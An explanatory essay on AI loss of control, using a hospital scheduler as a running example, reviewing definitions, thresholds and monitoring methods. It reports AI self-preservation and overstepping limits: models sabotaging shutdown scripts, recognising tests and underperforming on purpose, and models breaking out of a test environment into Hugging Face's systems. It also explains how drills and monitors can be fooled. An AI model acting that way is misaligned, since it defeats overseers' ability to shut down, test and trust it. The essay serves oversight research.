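| Nobody could ever make it stop reliably | A proof that every method fails | One reliable method |

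*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour. The researchers gave models a series of tasks in a closed environment and tried to shut the environment down partway through. OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, which shows conclusively that the script did not reliably control it. When the researchers told models more clearly that shutdown took priority, sabotage became rarer, although some models still did it. The original failures therefore didn't show that better control was impossible, and a switch outside the environment would have worked throughout.

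Failed attempts to explain a system are also weak evidence that it can't be explained. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that a good explanation of the hip patients' delays exists, and that their method would find an existing one a quarter of the time. If the method fails, the chance that an explanation exists falls only to 43%. Ten independent failures would lower it to about 5%, but ten attempts with the same method may all fail for the same reason.

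Saying that a system has become unexplainable or uncontrollable implies that it used to be explainable or controllable, which often nobody checked. If the engineers could answer last year's questions about the scheduler but can't answer this year's, the scheduler may have changed, or people may have started asking harder questions. The hospital can tell which only by asking the engineers last year's questions about the new version.

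### Why nobody can certify high complexity

A proof could show that no explanation exists without anyone having to try them all. One approach would be to prove that a system has no short exact description, meaning that its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is high. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of this theory, proved that this approach fails for all but fairly short descriptions. His argument needs only a few steps:

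1. Choose a proof system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules that lets a computer check any proof. Assume that it never proves anything false.
2. Write a program called Search. It goes through every possible proof, shortest first, looking for one that shows that some object *x* has a complexity of more than a million bits. When it finds such a proof, it prints *x* and stops.
3. Measure Search. It has to contain the axioms, the rules, the instructions for going through the proofs and the number one million. Suppose all this takes 10,000 bits.
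4. Suppose Search finds a proof and prints *x*. Then a program of 10,000 bits has produced *x*, although the proof says that every program that can do so is longer than a million bits. The proof system has proved something false, which contradicts the assumption. No such proof can exist for any *x*.

The same argument works for a billion bits, because Search would be only about ten bits longer. It works for any limit clearly above 10,000 bits. Every proof system has such a limit, though it differs from system to system.

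The unprovable statements are mostly true. For example, a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of more than a million bits. People can prove that nearly all such records are this complex, but they can't prove it of any particular one. They could add the statement about one record as an axiom. The axioms would then contain the whole record, which would make Search longer than a million bits and remove the contradiction, but nobody would have a reason to trust the new axiom.

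People may be able to prove that a learned system's behaviour is simpler than it looks by finding a short program that reproduces it, but beyond the limit they can never prove that it is as complex as it looks. Under the theorems of Rao and of Suzuki and Wang, an exact explanation has to be long only if the system or output is highly complex. By Chaitin's result, nobody can confirm that a particular large network, or a particular year of bookings, meets that condition.

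Failing to compress something doesn't confirm that it is unexplainable. Ordinary compression software can't find the pattern in a million digits of pi, but a short program can print them all. Chaitin's result also leaves open whether inexact explanations exist, which are the only kind most people need.

### Limits that can be proved

Chaitin's argument depends on allowing any program to count as a description. If only certain kinds count, a computer can sometimes check them all.

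Suppose again that the scheduler uses ten yes-or-no facts to decide whether to move an operation, and the hospital wants a rule based on only two of them. There are 45 pairs of facts. Each pair divides the 1,024 possible cases into four groups, and the best rule for that pair gives each group whichever answer is more common in it. A computer can check all 45 pairs instantly. If the best of these rules matches the scheduler's decision in 80% of the cases, the hospital has proved that no two-fact rule can explain more of them.

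Such a proof shows only that one kind of explanation fails. Suppose the scheduler moves an operation exactly when an odd number of the ten facts are true. That rule is a complete explanation and fits on one line, but any rule that ignores at least one of the facts gets exactly half the cases right, no better than a coin toss. This is because the cases form pairs that differ only in an ignored fact, and the rule gives both cases in a pair the same answer even though the right answers differ.

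Checking every candidate soon takes a lot of computation. If each rule uses five of 1,000 facts, there are about eight trillion sets of facts to check. Limiting how long programs run also removes Chaitin's obstacle, because a computer could then run every program of up to 30 bits for a million steps each. There are about two billion such programs, and each extra bit doubles the number.

The hospital can act without a proof of this kind. It can set a standard for explanations, such as the earlier 99% rule about free beds, and a deadline, such as a month after each update. If no explanation meets the standard by the deadline, the scheduler is unexplained for the hospital's purposes, which is reason enough to restrict what it does.

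### Testing control when the system may recognise the test

Control concerns what would happen if people intervened, so the logs of a night without overrides can't show whether the hospital has it.

Suppose the staff override bookings 300 times in drills and every override works. If the real failure rate were 1% or more, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be less than 5%. This is good evidence that failures are rare, but only on nights like the drill nights, and only if the scheduler behaves the same whether or not it detects a drill.

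Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. It quotes reasoning in which the model o3 considered whether its task was an alignment test and whether to do badly on purpose so that developers would deploy it. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

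Published rates of how often models recognize tests depend on how researchers measure recognition. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as tests or real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic found that in about 13% of transcripts from an automated test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test. That probably underestimates recognition, because a model can notice a test without writing that down. Both figures describe models from 2025. When told to, a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was able to fail an evaluation on purpose without being detected.

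Tests can become much less informative even if a system recognises only some of them. Suppose the scheduler ignores 10% of overrides in real use but obeys every override that it recognises as a drill. If it recognises 80% of drills, it will ignore the override in only 2% of all drills. In 50 drills, the hospital would have a 36% chance of seeing no failures. If the scheduler recognised none of the drills, that chance would be about 0.5%.

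The manager can avoid this problem for small interventions by making them real. She could cancel one harmless booking at random every night and check whether it stays cancelled. Because the cancellation is real, the scheduler can't distinguish it from any other. But she can't shut down the scheduler during a major emergency as a test. A system could accept small cancellations and still resist a permanent shutdown, so the method leaves out the cases that matter most.

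Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, has argued since May 2026 that, for this reason, evaluators need deeper access to models' internals. Apollo's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also warns against inferring safety from an absence of incidents. It describes a state of vulnerability, in which a system already has enough ability, access and permission to cause a disaster but nothing has yet triggered one. The incident record in that state would be as clean as if people were safe.

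### Decline without a clear boundary

Suppose 99.9% of the manager's overrides take effect within a minute, and this share falls by half a percentage point every month. Nobody could name the month in which she lost control, just as nobody can say which grain's removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. But she clearly has control at 99.9% and lacks it at 10%, so some judgements are sound even without a sharp boundary.

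The hospital can choose a cutoff, such as 98%, and agree to suspend the scheduler if the share falls below it. The exact number is arbitrary, but the hospital should choose it before the decline begins, because afterwards it can find a reason each month to accept a slightly lower share. It also has to compare the share with a fixed starting point. An alarm set to sound when the share falls by two points within a month would miss a gradual decline of 12 points over two years.

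Some boundaries are fairly sharp, yet nobody notices when the hospital crosses them. Suppose that to manage without the scheduler, it needs six clerks who can draw up a list by hand. It has 12, and one leaves every two months. After 14 months only five remain, but nothing in the theatres changes that day. The staff find out when the scheduler next fails, perhaps years later. The decision they most regret may be one they made when there were still nine clerks.

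*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), the full report behind Apollo's summary, calls loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to identify when it happens, especially in advance. The harm may also come long after control is lost.

A gradual decline in oversight may be easier to see in the operators than in the system. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence. They found that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators check outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to give up. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that monitors in such cases should watch how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does.

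The hospital could do this by planting a few bad bookings and counting how many the manager catches. Airports test security staff this way, with X-ray machines that sometimes insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag. If the manager caught nine in ten last year and catches four in ten now, her oversight has declined, even if the scheduler has improved and every override still works.

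### How bad must it get before people have lost control?

Published definitions of loss of control differ widely on severity and recovery. For someone who has to decide whether an event counts, these differences are a more pressing problem than the one Chin and colleagues raise, which is that such accounts describe how people could lose control without defining control itself.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report counts a case as loss of control only if systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether cases where recovery was possible but slow and expensive would count. The 2026 wording includes those cases.

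*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition on the grounds that its wording limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The wording is broader than that. A system could be extremely costly to bring back under control without threatening civilisation, and the Safety Report says that the scenarios vary in severity. The Safety Report concentrates on *active* loss of control, in which systems undermine human control, and treats *passive* loss, in which people rely on AI too much to keep exercising control, separately. Gradual disempowerment would mostly be passive.

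The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require that recovery be difficult. Stix and colleagues point out that, taken literally, it describes things that already happen, such as when a coding agent wiped a company's production database after people had told it not to change anything. They argue for a narrower reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and systemic risks must have a significant impact on the EU market. Their reading is reasonable, but it makes loss of control depend partly on the size of the market effects.

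The lowest threshold for loss of control is in a bill that the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, joined by "or", including acting contrary to instructions, operating beyond the intended scope, and subverting oversight or shutdown. The last is behaving unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". If the harm condition applies only to that last item, a chatbot that answers in English when its user asked for French has produced a loss-of-control scenario. If it applies to all seven, hardly any system has produced one.

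*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also sets a low bar for loss of control, under which developers lose control when they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Requiring prediction is demanding in an unusual way, because the hospital wouldn't need a scheduler if it could predict every list that a good one would produce.

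Stix and colleagues use degrees instead of one cutoff. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed the 12 on two scales, for *severity* (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and *persistence* (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and distinguished three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
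- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe as possible and permanent, as in human extinction. The other four belong here.

Stix and colleagues put the boundary between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion, and adjusted that threshold for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which would have made the boundary much lower. Apollo describes the boundaries as approximate.

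Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both scales, which is a bigger weakness. Their graph therefore can't show an event that does little damage but is impossible to stop, or one that does enormous damage in an hour and then ends. Suppose an AI system took permanent control of a country's government and ran its economy well. The economic loss might be zero, which would make the takeover a deviation on their graph, but few people would call it one.

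### The Hugging Face incident

These definitions lead to different conclusions about the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face's systems. For ten days, neither the public nor Hugging Face knew whose models had done it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Weekend of 11 July | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent, without knowing who is responsible |
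| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI says that METR and Redwood Research are assessing the models' behaviour |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research organisations publish their findings |

The dates come from several accounts. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* covers the disclosure, which Hugging Face made alongside a report to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) gave its own account on 21 July and later added the news about outside reviewers. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, the company held two of its most capable models responsible. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* covers the August findings.

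Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the models seem to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. It could defend its own systems, but it couldn't switch off models running on someone else's computers, and it didn't know whom to ask. OpenAI presumably could have switched them off at any time if it had known what they were doing.

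The last column below is the author's reading, not a finding by the bodies that wrote the definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Was this a loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Systems outside anyone's control, with recovery extremely costly or impossible | No, because recovery took days |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes if taken literally, but probably not if it must also significantly affect the EU market |
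| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Any of seven kinds of behaviour | Yes, because the models went beyond their intended scope, unless every item requires harm to humanity |
| Apollo's three degrees | A degree of severity and persistence | Only a deviation, if the damage came to less than about $1.4 billion |
| *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* | Developers can't reliably predict or steer the system | Yes, because OpenAI did neither |

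The disagreement comes largely from the definitions' different purposes. A law that requires developers to report incidents needs a low threshold, since small failures may give warning of large ones. Stix and colleagues make this point when they call some deviations canaries in the coal mine. A plan for a national emergency needs a high threshold, or officials will soon ignore it. It is a mistake to apply a definition written for one purpose to the other, for example by dismissing an incident because control returned within days.

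The Safety Report's definition is also hard to apply during an event, because it depends on how difficult recovery is, and people can only guess at that until they have tried to recover. On 16 July, nobody outside OpenAI could have said whether recovery would be easy, because nobody knew what had to be recovered.

The incident was also an early test of whether people outside a company can detect trouble with its systems. Bollinger and colleagues had published their proposals on 23 June, less than three weeks earlier, and acknowledged that they had no confirmed case to check them against. They rated unexpected connections to outside systems as a valuable sign of trouble, but one that outsiders would find hard to see without regulatory powers. The victim saw the connections, but nobody outside OpenAI publicly traced them to their source before the company did.

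### Thresholds that people can use

Aviation has a threshold that pilots can read from their instruments. For many years, the industry's training guide defined an *upset* as an aeroplane unintentionally exceeding any of these limits:

- nose more than 25 degrees up
- nose more than 10 degrees down
- wings banked more than 45 degrees
- an airspeed inappropriate for the conditions, even within the other limits

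Pilots can often recover from an upset, so it is not yet a loss of control. They use the numerical thresholds to decide when to stop what they are doing and start recovering. A 2017 revision put more weight on unintended divergence from normal flight, which lets a pilot respond before the bank angle reaches 45 degrees.

The hospital could set similar limits for its scheduler. For example, staff would suspend it before investigating the cause if more than one override in 50 failed to take effect within a minute, or if it ever tried to use a database without permission. OpenAI's slow shutdown of a research run in September 2026 would have triggered limits like these.

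But limits on a few measurements can't detect failures in things that nobody measures. An aeroplane can fly into a mountain with its wings level, its nose steady and its speed correct, which investigators call controlled flight into terrain. The hip patients' growing waits were a failure of this kind, because each booking and override was within limits. Engineers also know which few measurements show that an aircraft is in danger of falling, but they have no such knowledge for learned systems.

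Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, start from the harm instead. They use STAMP, an approach to accidents developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which treats safety as a matter of keeping a whole system within stated constraints. If the system leaves those constraints, its controllers have lost control, whether or not any part has broken. A companion method called STPA looks for ways in which this could happen. For the scheduler it might go like this:

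1. Name the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Patients may come to harm if they wait too long, so one constraint is that hip patients must not wait more than four weeks longer than others.
2. Draw the control structure. The board directs the manager, she can override the scheduler, and her screen tells her what it is doing.
3. Look for unsafe control actions, including missing ones. The manager might fail to intervene while hip patients' waits are growing.
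4. Ask what could cause that. Her screen shows only the waits of cancer patients, so her picture of the system is wrong.

This analysis would catch the drift that the aviation-style limits missed, and would do so before the scheduler made its first booking. It also places the fault in the screen, not the scheduler, which behaved as its developers had trained it to.

STAMP can only catch violations of constraints that somebody thought of. It can also make a system look controlled just because it stays within those constraints. A scheduler that would ignore a shutdown command is still within its constraints if it has never received one. The hospital could add a constraint that the scheduler must stop when told to, but checking it would require the same interventions as before. Barrett and colleagues examined only a simple control system in normal operation. They leave systems with several AI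 agents, systems that modify themselves, and systems with no single controller to later work, and they leave open whether the approach would work for artificial general intelligence.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, watches for kinds of behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who work there, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They list seven indicators:

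- *scheming*, or secretly pursuing other goals while seeming aligned
- *manipulation* of vulnerable users or of operators
- *deception*
- *self-preserving behaviour*, such as avoiding shutdown
- *unauthorised resource acquisition*
- *goal misgeneralisation*, or competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training
- *drift* in a model's behaviour after deployment

A scale from 0 to 5 describes how widespread and serious the indicators are. At level 0, no indicator has appeared anywhere. At level 1, indicators appear only in research, and at level 2, a few isolated ones appear in real use. Level 3 involves consistent patterns across several deployments, or two indicators in the same system. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work.

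Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say what the current level is, but they write that each of the seven indicators has appeared in production as well as in experiments. By their definitions, that rules out levels 0 and 1. The scale is hard to apply above level 1, partly because it isn't clear whether level 4 requires all four of its main conditions or only some. The Hugging Face incident is also hard to place because it began in a test, which suggests a low level, but harmed a real company, which suggests a high one.

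The scale also depends on how many incidents people notice. If a system gets better at hiding its scheming, the count may fall and the warning level with it, so we need tests that don't depend on the system revealing its scheming. The count may also rise if ten times as many hospitals use the same scheduler, even though the scheduler hasn't changed. Reporting incidents per thousand hours of use would fix this. Several of the indicators also require judging what a system is aiming at, which can be hard without some explanation of how it works.

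All seven indicators describe what AI systems do, so none would show that a manager has stopped checking or that a hospital has lost its clerks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge other limits: new abilities may cause trouble in ways nobody has listed, systems may already be in wide use by the time the scale reaches level 4, and they may act too fast for people to respond to a warning.

A hospital could combine the three approaches, since they have different weaknesses. The night manager could use numerical limits to decide when to suspend the scheduler, an STPA review to find out what her screen leaves out, and reports from other hospitals to learn about behaviour she hasn't yet seen. She would still have to cancel a real booking occasionally to check that it stayed cancelled.
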